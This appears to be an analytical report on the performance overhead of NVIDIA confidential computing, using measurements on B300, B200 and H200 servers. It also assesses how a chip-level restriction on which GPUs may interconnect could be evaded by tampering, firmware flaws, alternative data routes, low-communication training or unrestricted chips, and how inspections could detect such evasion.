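An authentication tag and prefix add proportionally more to small packets. For a packet with 64 bytes of data, a separate tag and prefix add 25%. Sharing one tag among several packets reduces this to about 9%, but the receiver then cannot check the first packet until the last has arrived.

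NVIDIA has not published the equivalent figures for NVLink. If encryption added 16 bytes to every 128 bytes of data, the data would get 128/144 of the bandwidth, or 89%. Tests on Blackwell have found almost exactly this figure. The match could be a coincidence, but the calculation shows that a link can lose about a tenth of its useful bandwidth even if the cipher hardware encrypts at full link speed.

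### Measurements of encrypted NVLink

The most informative test is in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026), which measured a server with eight Blackwell B300s and another with eight Hopper H200s. In confidential mode, the B300s encrypt their NVLink traffic and the H200s don't.

| Effect of confidential mode | B300, encrypted NVLink | H200, unencrypted NVLink |
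|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth kept in large transfers | 89% | 94% |
| Delay added to each small exchange | 10–15 microseconds | 9–13 microseconds |

The H200s lost 6% of their bandwidth without any encryption on the link, so the cipher may account for only about half of the B300s' 11% loss. The cipher cannot account for much of the delay, which is nearly the same on both chips. An AES circuit needs only a few dozen clock cycles, or tens of nanoseconds, to encrypt a block, and the measured delay is hundreds of times longer. Verma and Drean attribute the delay to work that NVIDIA's firmware does before each exchange in confidential mode, but they cannot confirm this because the firmware is closed.

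Khan and colleagues found similar losses on four B200s. Large transfers lost about 11% of their bandwidth when the GPU's dedicated copying hardware handled them, and about 18% when ordinary GPU programs did. The time for a short write rose from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. For operations involving all the GPUs at once, the paper reports a 10% loss, but the losses calculated from its figures are 16% for adding up numbers across the GPUs and 13% for having every GPU send data to every other. Khan and colleagues attribute all these losses to encryption, but the H200 results make that doubtful.

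Yin and Wang measured 510 GB/s between two B300s in one confidential virtual machine. They did not run the same test without protection, so we can't tell from this figure alone how much encryption slowed the transfer. The link's nominal speed is 900 GB/s in each direction, but unprotected transfers don't reach that either. The totals in Khan and colleagues' paper appear to add up the speeds for all 12 sender-receiver pairs among four GPUs. If so, each pair of B200s reached about 764 GB/s without protection and 673 GB/s with it. Yin and Wang's result is lower than both, which suggests that their method of copying was slower. If protection also reduced their speed by 11%, the unprotected speed would have been about 573 GB/s.

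### The detour between processor and GPU

Without TDISP, data moving to or from the GPU has to pass in encrypted form through a *bounce buffer*, a shared area of unprotected memory. This is meant to keep a hospital's records from the cloud company, not to control which GPUs may work together.

Yin and Wang studied this detour on the B300 by running the same tests with confidential computing on and off. Calculations that stayed on the GPU were almost unaffected. Large matrix multiplications ran at 0.998 of normal speed, and a chain of 96,000 multiplications took 0.12% longer. But when a program sent data from the processor to the GPU, the transfer speed fell from 55.5 GB/s to 11.3 GB/s, or 0.20 of normal. Using several separate programs at once raised the speed to about 0.62 of normal.

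Small transfers slowed down most, because each one has a fixed set-up time, which Yin and Wang estimate at about 330 microseconds, even for 32 bytes. In one test of a program that runs language models, 1,138 small transfers each took 44 times as long as normal and accounted for nearly all of the slowdown.

The effect on users depends on how often a model needs these transfers. Yin and Wang ran several models on a single B300, so NVLink did not affect the results.

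| Work on one B300 | Speed lost |
|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, with 1.19 requests per second | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 13.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 14.2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B, a mixture of experts | 24.7% |
| Gemma-4-26B, a mixture of experts | 27.6% |

The 1.1% figure is a misleading measure of overhead because the test sent so few requests that the GPU was idle some of the time. The mixture-of-experts models lost the most performance, probably because they need more small transfers for each piece of text.

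The relative loss also grows as GPUs get faster. The same model and software lost about 10% on a slower Blackwell card and 26% on the B300, because the B300 finished its calculations sooner but the detour took about as long on both cards.

Yin and Wang took most of their B300 figures from single runs and have since returned the hardware, so they rely only on large differences. A loss of 25% is good evidence of a real problem, but a difference of one or two percentage points could be chance.

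### How much can software recover?

The program in these tests, vLLM, normally prepares the next step while the previous results are still on their way back to the processor. In confidential mode the transfers block each other, so this overlap saves no time, and arranging it slows the program down. For Qwen3.6-27B, Yin and Wang raised the speed from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second by turning the overlap off with one setting. The speed without confidential computing was 4,522 tokens per second, so the change recovered 57% of the loss.

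They also wrote a patch of about 30 lines that moves the waiting to a separate part of the program. They write that it closes up to 92% of the gap, but their figures don't support this. In the test with 512 simultaneous requests, the speed was 6,020 tokens per second without protection, 5,026 with protection, and 5,518 with protection and the patch. The patch raised the speed to 92% of the unprotected speed, which closed only about half of the gap.

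Khan and colleagues had more success with another program, SGLang. On a single B200, the standard version lost 34% to 39%, and a patched version usually lost about 1% or less. With a large model spread over eight B200s and long answers, the patched version lost about 3%. They repeated that test five times in each mode, in two separate sessions, so this figure is more reliable than most of the others here. With short answers, the loss rose to about 14%, because processing the prompt takes a larger share of the time and involves heavy traffic between the GPUs.

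Running the same model on four GPUs instead of eight reduced the loss with long answers to 1.5% and kept 94% of the speed. Fewer GPUs may therefore be the better choice for a model that fits on them.

Model loading times can improve even more. GPT-OSS-120B took 287 seconds to load onto a B300 in confidential mode with the standard software. Yin and Wang reduced this to 8.4 seconds by sending the data through several connections opened in advance.

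Software changes may become less important as hardware improves. TDISP should eventually remove the detour for everyone.

### Switches that can no longer add

NVIDIA's NVLink switches can send one GPU's data to many others at once, which is called *multicast*, and can add up numbers from several GPUs on the way. This speeds up the averaging of gradients. Without help from the switches, N GPUs can pass the numbers around a ring, which takes 2N − 2 steps, or 14 for eight GPUs. NVIDIA describes a method that uses multicast to do this in two steps. With eight GPUs, the switches also reduce the amount each GPU sends from 1.75 times the size of its own data to a little over 1 times.

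Multicast doesn't work in Blackwell's confidential mode. Verma and Drean explain that the switches are outside the trusted boundary and so cannot work on unencrypted data. NVIDIA hasn't said whether the switches have the keys to read the data, but they probably don't, since they cannot add it up.

gentic.news' *Blackwell NVLink Breaks Confidential Compute, 61% Regression Reported* blames the loss of multicast for a 61% drop in speed when SGLang runs the model Qwen3.5-397B. The article attributes the figure to a GitHub ticket from the cloud company Verda, but does not link to the ticket or describe the test. Its original page also carries an "AI-Generated" label. The figure is therefore weak evidence, and the article's claim that no software patch can help looks wrong.

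NVIDIA tested the same model on B300s with a patched version of SGLang and lost between 1.0% and 7.5%. One patch lets SGLang use a fast routine without multicast, where the standard version would fall back to a slower one. If the 61% figure is genuine, it probably came from a program without this patch.

NVIDIA's summary of its results is too favourable, though. It advertises "up to 98%" of normal speed, but speed fell by 2% or less in only two of its 14 test settings, and by nearly 4% on average. NVIDIA also ran the unprotected tests without an SGLang option for faster communication between GPUs. If that option would have let SGLang use multicast more, the comparison omits some of the performance lost in confidential mode.

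NVIDIA sells the GPUs, and Confidential.ai, Tinfoil (where Verma and Drean work) and Phala (Yin and Wang's company) have a commercial interest in confidential computing, so none of them is entirely neutral. Tinfoil nevertheless published some of the highest losses.

### Training

Training matters most for a rule on which chips can work together, but it has been measured less. Khan and colleagues trained a 41-billion-parameter model on eight B200s. Confidential mode lengthened each step by 13%, from 13.95 to 15.8 seconds. A mixture-of-experts model took 11% longer in confidential mode than without it.

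When the first model used 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, protection made its steps 24% longer. Khan and colleagues attribute this to 8-bit arithmetic shortening the step, so that communication makes up more of it. But in their test the unprotected 8-bit step took 14.5 seconds, longer than the 16-bit step, so the cause is unclear.

Verma and Drean found larger losses:

| Model and GPUs | Training all the parameters | Training a small add-on |
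|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B on eight B300s | 21.0% | 29.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B on eight H200s | 18.0% | 32.3% |

Training a small add-on needs less arithmetic per step, so the fixed delays make up a larger share of the time. Although the H200s' NVLink traffic was unencrypted, they lost about as much as the B300s. The models differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that encrypting the links causes only a small part of the loss. Each figure comes from one run in each mode.

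All of these tests used a single server, and the slowdown would be much greater in a large cluster. Khan and colleagues explain that confidential mode stops network cards from reading GPU memory directly, so data for another server has to go through the bounce buffer. They did not measure the effect. A B200 typically has a network card that carries 50 GB/s in each direction, but the bounce buffer handles only about 10 GB/s for each GPU. Exchanges between servers could therefore take about five times as long, which would make today's full confidential mode a poor choice for training a frontier model.

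### What would a peer rule need to pay for?

If GPUs only checked each other's certificates when they connected, they would lose very little time. If each GPU in a rack of 72 checks the other 71, and each check takes 50 milliseconds, the checks take about 3.6 seconds. Meta's run on 16,000 H100s had about nine interruptions a day. Repeating all the checks after every interruption would take about half a minute a day, or 0.04% of the time. Even at a full second per check, it would take about 0.7%.

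Confidential computing already works like this on a smaller scale. NVIDIA says that attestation is typically a one-time event at startup and does not slow individual requests. *OpenPcc* (2026), a system for running language models privately on H100s, reuses attestation results for a while, which reduces the added time to a few milliseconds per request.

A check at connection does not stop an operator from attaching another chip afterwards. Encrypting the link does, but it adds costs:

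| Cost | Check at connection only | Check and encrypted links | Blackwell's full confidential mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking identities | seconds per restart | seconds per restart | seconds per restart or more |
| Link bandwidth | none | probably 5–11%, perhaps more for some transfers | 11–18% |
| Cipher hardware | none for the link | probably under 1% of the chip | same |
| Addition in the switches | still works | lost, unless the switches have keys | lost |
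| Delay per exchange between GPUs | none | unknown | 10–15 microseconds |
| Detour between processor and GPU | none | none | about 80% of bandwidth for a single program |

The middle column is partly guesswork, because nobody has published a test of encrypted NVLink with the rest of confidential mode turned off. If the long delays come from other parts of that mode, as the H200 results suggest, a peer rule could avoid most of them.

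The effect on a training run depends on how much time the GPUs spend waiting for NVLink. If a link loses 11% of its bandwidth, each transfer takes about 12% longer. If the GPUs spend a quarter of each step waiting for transfers, the step takes about 3% longer, and a 90-day run finishes nearly three days late. If they spent all their time waiting, the delay would be about 11 days.

These figures leave out another effect of encryption, which is that switches without keys can no longer add up the numbers passing through them. For training that relies on this addition, losing it could matter more than the cipher. Giving the switches keys, as Petrie and Aarne suggest, could avoid the loss, but the switches would then have to enforce the peer rule too. Sending unencrypted data with authentication tags would not solve the problem, because a switch that adds up numbers produces a new message and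 cannot make a valid tag for it without a key. The tags would also take up as much of the link as they do with encryption.

For Rubin, NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises performance "comparable to unencrypted models" but gives no measurements. Rubin's NVLink is faster than Blackwell's, so it needs more cipher circuits, but these should still take up very little of the chip. For a peer rule, it matters more whether Rubin's switches can add up the values in encrypted traffic. If they can't, a rack of 72 GPUs would need 142 steps to average its gradients in a ring.

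## How well would the restriction hold against the chips' own operator?

A rule limiting which chips can link to each other would probably hold against a company that could lose its business by cheating, but it would be much weaker against a state that kept inspectors out. The operator would probably not need to break the encryption, because it could more easily break into a few chips, send data by a route the rule does not cover, train in a way that needs less communication, or use chips without the restriction. All of this assumes that the operator cannot turn the protection off and that nobody has stolen the authorising key, since either failure would defeat the rule on its own.

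### Breaking into a chip

The operator has the chips in its own building and can open them. NVIDIA's confidential computing is not designed to protect against sophisticated physical attacks, and CNAS notes that makers do not typically design such features to withstand a well-resourced attacker who has the hardware.

According to SecurityWeek, academic researchers showed in 2025 that someone with physical access to a server's memory could steal the keys that make attestation reports trustworthy, which also undermined the protection of NVIDIA's GPUs. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no fix, because its protection does not cover physical attacks. Intel (2025) took the same position. Schneier objected in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that these protections are supposed to withstand physical access.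 His objection is even stronger for a peer rule, because the operator always has physical access.

These attacks targeted the CPU's side of the server, so they could undermine a scheme in which the CPU's host security manager decides which accelerators get keys. A peer check in the GPU's own firmware would not depend on the server's memory, so the operator would have to attack the GPU itself. That takes a specialised laboratory and skilled staff. O'Gara and colleagues report that some of the equipment is getting cheaper, though smaller circuits under more layers of wiring make it harder to find the right spot to attack.

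Unlike with HDCP, breaking into one GPU gives the operator only that GPU's keys. To free 10,000 GPUs from the restriction this way, the operator would have to break into all 10,000.

A common proposal is to put each chip in a case with sensors and erase the chip's keys if anyone opens the case. O'Gara and colleagues point out that much of the research on such protection concerns small devices like smart cards. An AI chip draws hundreds of watts, so its case has to let heat out without letting an attacker in. False alarms would also be a nuisance, since a cluster of 32,000 chips would have almost nine a day if each case gave one every ten years.

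### Flaws in firmware and standards

A firmware flaw is more dangerous than a physical attack because an operator who learns of one can exploit it on every chip with that version of the firmware, with almost no extra effort per chip.

The industry's record gives reason for concern. According to Baker and colleagues, individual researchers with small budgets have several times defeated the hardware security of leading companies. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke Intel's Trusted Platform Module, which had a high security certification. Baker and colleagues attribute these failures partly to incentives, because stronger security can slow a chip or delay its release.

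Compulsory updates that can't be rolled back would fix most firmware flaws, but not mistakes in the silicon. Baker and colleagues warn that fixing one of those could mean replacing millions of chips. O'Gara and colleagues are more hopeful, because data centres replace accelerators every few years and attackers would have to start again with each generation. But the maker can fix only the flaws it knows about, and an operator that found one would have a strong incentive not to report it.

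Standards also have flaws. In December 2025, CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerabilities identified in PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protocol specification* (2025) described three in IDE, the encryption for PCIe. Intel employees discovered them, according to The Hacker News (2025). Each might let an attacker with physical or low-level access to the link make a receiver accept old or incorrect data.

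PCI-SIG drafted a correction, which will be part of versions 6.5 and 7.1 of the PCIe standard. Makers can also apply it to devices that follow version 5. The CERT Coordination Center listed AMD and Intel products as affected and NVIDIA's as unaffected. AMD rated the severity of each flaw at 1.8 out of 10 in *PCIe Specification Issues* (2025).

The low rating seems right for a peer rule too, because none of the flaws reveals a key. Replaying old packets would not help an unapproved chip join a group. One flaw could let leftover data from a device's previous user reach the next user. This might carry data between groups when a chip moved, but only the small amount still in transit.

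### Routes around NVLink

Securing NVLink does not restrict data that leaves the GPU by another port. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe how Blackwell protects NVLink and the path to the CPU separately. A GPU that rejects a connection to a peer over NVLink could still pass its data to the CPU, which could forward it to another GPU in the same server or send it over the data-centre network.

The other routes are slower, but not slow enough. In the example of 500 groups of 64 chips, each group has to send 800 GB per training step, or 12.5 GB per chip. The table shows how long a Rubin GPU would take to send 12.5 GB, using NVIDIA's revised figure for NVLink 6.

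| Route | Speed in one direction | Time to send 12.5 GB |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink 6 | 1,500 GB/s | 0.008 seconds |
| To the CPU over NVLink-C2C, if two GPUs share it equally | 450 GB/s | 0.03 seconds |
| Data-centre network | 225 GB/s | 0.06 seconds |
| To the CPU over PCIe 6 | 128 GB/s | 0.1 seconds |
| Any route with a limit of 1 GB/s per chip | 1 GB/s | 12.5 seconds |

H100s take about six seconds to do the computing for one training step. Even if Rubin GPUs did it in 0.6 seconds, averaging gradients between groups of chips over the network would make each step only about a tenth longer. A rule that covered only NVLink would therefore stop an operator from splitting one layer of a model across extra chips at full speed, but would barely slow the averaging of gradients between groups.

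O'Gara and colleagues expect the route through the CPU to slow training, and suggest adding a delay to PCIe connections to discourage it further. A delay would slow small, frequent exchanges the most, but gradient averaging sends a lot of data at once, so a bandwidth limit would work better.

The limit would have to apply at every port of the GPU. This is simpler than enforcing it across the whole data centre, because all data leaving the GPU passes through one of those ports, wherever it goes next. The operator would then have to break into the GPU to get round the limit, whereas the routes in the table need only ordinary software and cables.

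### A few chips that join many groups

The operator would have to compromise only a few GPUs. O'Gara and colleagues point out that these could carry averaged gradients between groups that are supposed to be separate. If tampering is possible but expensive, a peer rule is therefore much cheaper to defeat than a rule that the operator has to remove from each chip.

Suppose that each group of 64 H100s may send only 1 GB/s to the outside in total, and that the operator has removed the limit from some of the chips. Each of these can send 50 GB/s over the network. The other chips in the group add up their gradients as usual and pass the result to the compromised ones. Leaving out the time for that, a run that would take 90 days on one large cluster would take:

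| Compromised chips in each group | Total, out of 32,000 | Length of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 33 years |
| 1 | 500 | 11 months |
| 4 | 2,000 | 5 months |
| 8 | 4,000 | 4 months |

Breaking into fewer than 2% of the chips would therefore undo most of the rule's effect. The encryption would not prevent this, because each compromised chip is a genuine member of its group and has valid keys.

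A second limit outside the chips would make the restriction harder to bypass. Trusted network cards or switches could measure how much data leaves each group of chips, so the operator would have to defeat them as well. O'Gara and colleagues suggest applying a similar principle inside the hardware, with several protections that check one another and that an attacker cannot study one at a time.

### Training that needs little communication

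An operator might not have to break the restriction on links, because some training methods need only infrequent communication between copies of a model. In DiLoCo, which Douillard and colleagues published in 2023, each copy trains alone for many steps and then shares only the overall change in its parameters. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that DiLoCo worked with up to 500 steps between exchanges, with only a small loss of quality.

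Applied to the 500 groups, with no compromised chips and the same limit of 1 GB/s per group, the arithmetic looks like this:

1. Each group trains alone for 500 steps of six seconds, or 3,000 seconds.
2. It then spends 800 seconds exchanging data, so the run takes 27% longer, or 114 days.
3. The model learns less from the same amount of computing. Epoch AI gives a loss equivalent to 1.5 times less computing for eight groups. If the loss keeps growing at that rate, 500 groups would need about 3.4 times as much computing as a single cluster.
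4. The run therefore takes a little over a year.

That is a serious disadvantage for a developer in a race, but ordinary training under the same limit would take 33 years. The estimate of 3.4 is extrapolated from much smaller experiments, so the real figure could be quite different.

Developers have already used such methods to train fairly large models over the internet. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes what was then the largest such run. Each participant had at least eight B200s and trained for 30 steps between exchanges. Participants sent only the largest changes, rounded to two bits each, which reduced the data more than 146-fold. About 20 participants took part (Clark, 2026, *ImportAI 449*).

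The next table compares the model with two earlier models trained over the internet and with Llama 2, which Meta trained in a conventional cluster. The test is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on which guessing scores about 25%. The operation counts are estimates that assume six operations per parameter per token.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
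| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 32.7% |
| Consilience 40B | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 65.6% |

Covenant-72B matched Llama 2 on this test with less computing, but Lidin and colleagues caution that the training data and methods differed. Llama 2 also did better on several other tests. Clark compares Covenant-72B to a model that people would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024. Training Covenant-72B took about 1/200 as much computing as a run of 10^26 operations.

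Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and getting scores, is even easier to spread out. Most of the chips only generate attempts, so they need occasional copies of the updated model but do not exchange gradients. In 2025 the company Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines or clusters this way to train INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters.

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest models trained over the internet had used about 1,000 times less computing than frontier models. Their scale had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier models, but Epoch AI did not expect them to catch up this decade, mainly because the small groups behind them could not assemble enough chips. It saw bandwidth as a smaller obstacle and expected the largest companies to keep building better data centres rather than train over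 the internet.

This is less reassuring for a peer rule than it sounds. A large company under the rule would already have the chips, perhaps all in one building with reliable connections, and the rule would have taken away its better option. The company might also be acting legally, since a rule that allows 1 GB/s limits how fast data moves but not what it contains.

A regulator could respond by lowering the limit. At 10 MB/s per group, the same exchange would take 22 hours, but compressing the data a hundredfold would cut that to about 13 minutes. Legitimate users would suffer more, because copying a 400 GB model out of a group would take 11 hours. O'Gara and colleagues expect low-communication training to weaken cluster limits more than licences or location checks, which apply to each chip wherever it is. A regulator could therefore also limit the total number of chips one company may use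 for a training run, but it would have to enforce this by means other than the links.

### Chips without the restriction

An operator with enough money and a willing seller could avoid the restriction altogether by buying older chips, which lack it. Epoch AI estimated that in late 2025 the world's NVIDIA, Google and Amazon AI chips had the computing power of 15.7 million H100s. The 32,000 chips in the example are 0.2% of that. The stock of unrestricted chips will keep growing until makers add the restriction.

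Other chipmakers could leave the restriction out of their chips. O'Gara and colleagues note that Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI have been designing their own. People have also connected gaming GPUs for AI training, against NVIDIA's terms of service. In 2023, there were reports of assembly lines that rebuilt gaming cards for data centres.

A government could apply the rule at the factories, because three companies (TSMC, Samsung and Intel) make nearly all the most advanced chips, whoever designs them. Ansari warns that this concentration may not last. China is investing heavily in its own production, and experts disagree about whether it is generations behind or close to recent Western designs. Very strict controls might also give China more reason to develop its own chips.

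O'Gara and colleagues therefore favour mechanisms that makers can add to existing chips. A peer rule added this way would require new firmware for Blackwell and later GPUs, but that firmware could not reach chips whose location is unknown.

### A company, a smuggling network and a state

Ansari divides adversaries into commercial firms, well-resourced groups outside government, and states. A smuggling network is one example of the middle group.

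| Adversary | Easiest way round the rule | What holds it back |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Training methods that need little communication | Slower training, legal penalties and employees who might report a violation |
| Smuggling network | Older chips, or a firmware flaw that works on every chip | Buyers want chips that work without laboratory treatment |
| State | Unrestricted chips, or a few hundred compromised ones | Cost, and the risk of discovery if it has signed an agreement |

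Ansari expects companies to look mainly for flaws in software, which signed firmware and secure boot can largely address. Smugglers might also attack individual chips with equipment that anyone can buy, but Ansari doubts they could do so on an industrial scale.

Ansari is somewhat reassured by the claim that even a state could not afford to alter thousands of chips one by one. That argument holds for a mechanism that the attacker has to remove from every chip, but it is much weaker for a peer rule, because 500 compromised chips could join 500 groups. A state with its own semiconductor laboratories might well be able to compromise that many chips. It might also plant a weakness during design or manufacture, which would affect every chip in a production run.

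### Inspections instead of tamper-proof chips

O'Gara and colleagues define a tamper-proof chip as one that no relevant attacker has the means to alter. A tamper-evident chip is a more modest goal. An attacker can still alter it, but an inspector can detect the change quickly and cheaply.

One protection against tampering uses the tiny differences between individual cases. Sensors measure a case's electrical properties, and the chip derives a key from the measurements. Drilling a hole changes the measurements, so the chip can no longer derive the same key or decrypt what it has stored. The case needs no battery during shipping because the chip checks the case at its next startup.

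CNAS calls tamper evidence a promising and relatively feasible next step where occasional inspections are possible, and proposes working towards tamper-proof chips later. It estimates that adequate hardware security would take leading firms 18 months to four years. Ansari also prefers tamper evidence and compares it to the work of International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors.

Inspections suit a peer rule well, because an operator needs at least one compromised chip in every group it wants to join to the others. Suppose that 500 of the 32,000 chips are compromised and inspectors examine 300 at random. If they always recognise tampering, their chance of finding at least one is

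1 − (1 − 500/32,000)^300 ≈ 99%.

If only ten chips are compromised, the chance of detection falls to about 9%. But ten chips could join only ten groups, or 640 chips, which is far too few for a run of 10^26 operations. Compromising more chips would allow a larger run but also make detection more likely.

The calculation holds only if inspectors can choose any chip. They would need a register of every chip the operator has, or the operator could keep the compromised ones somewhere else. They would also have to return regularly, since an operator could compromise the chips just after a visit. Inspections would not detect a firmware flaw that left no trace, or an operator that trained within the bandwidth limit.

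Tamper evidence is useful only if inspectors can examine the chips. They would have to find a smuggled chip first, and a state outside an agreement has no duty to open its data centres to them. Baker and colleagues suggest that intelligence agencies could collect evidence without a government's cooperation, but consider it unclear how well this would work. Agencies are more likely to notice a large data centre than a few altered chips inside it.

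A state could also admit inspectors while it was buying chips and expel them later. If permissions expired, its remaining large groups would gradually lose their high-speed links, but any chips whose check it had already removed would keep working.
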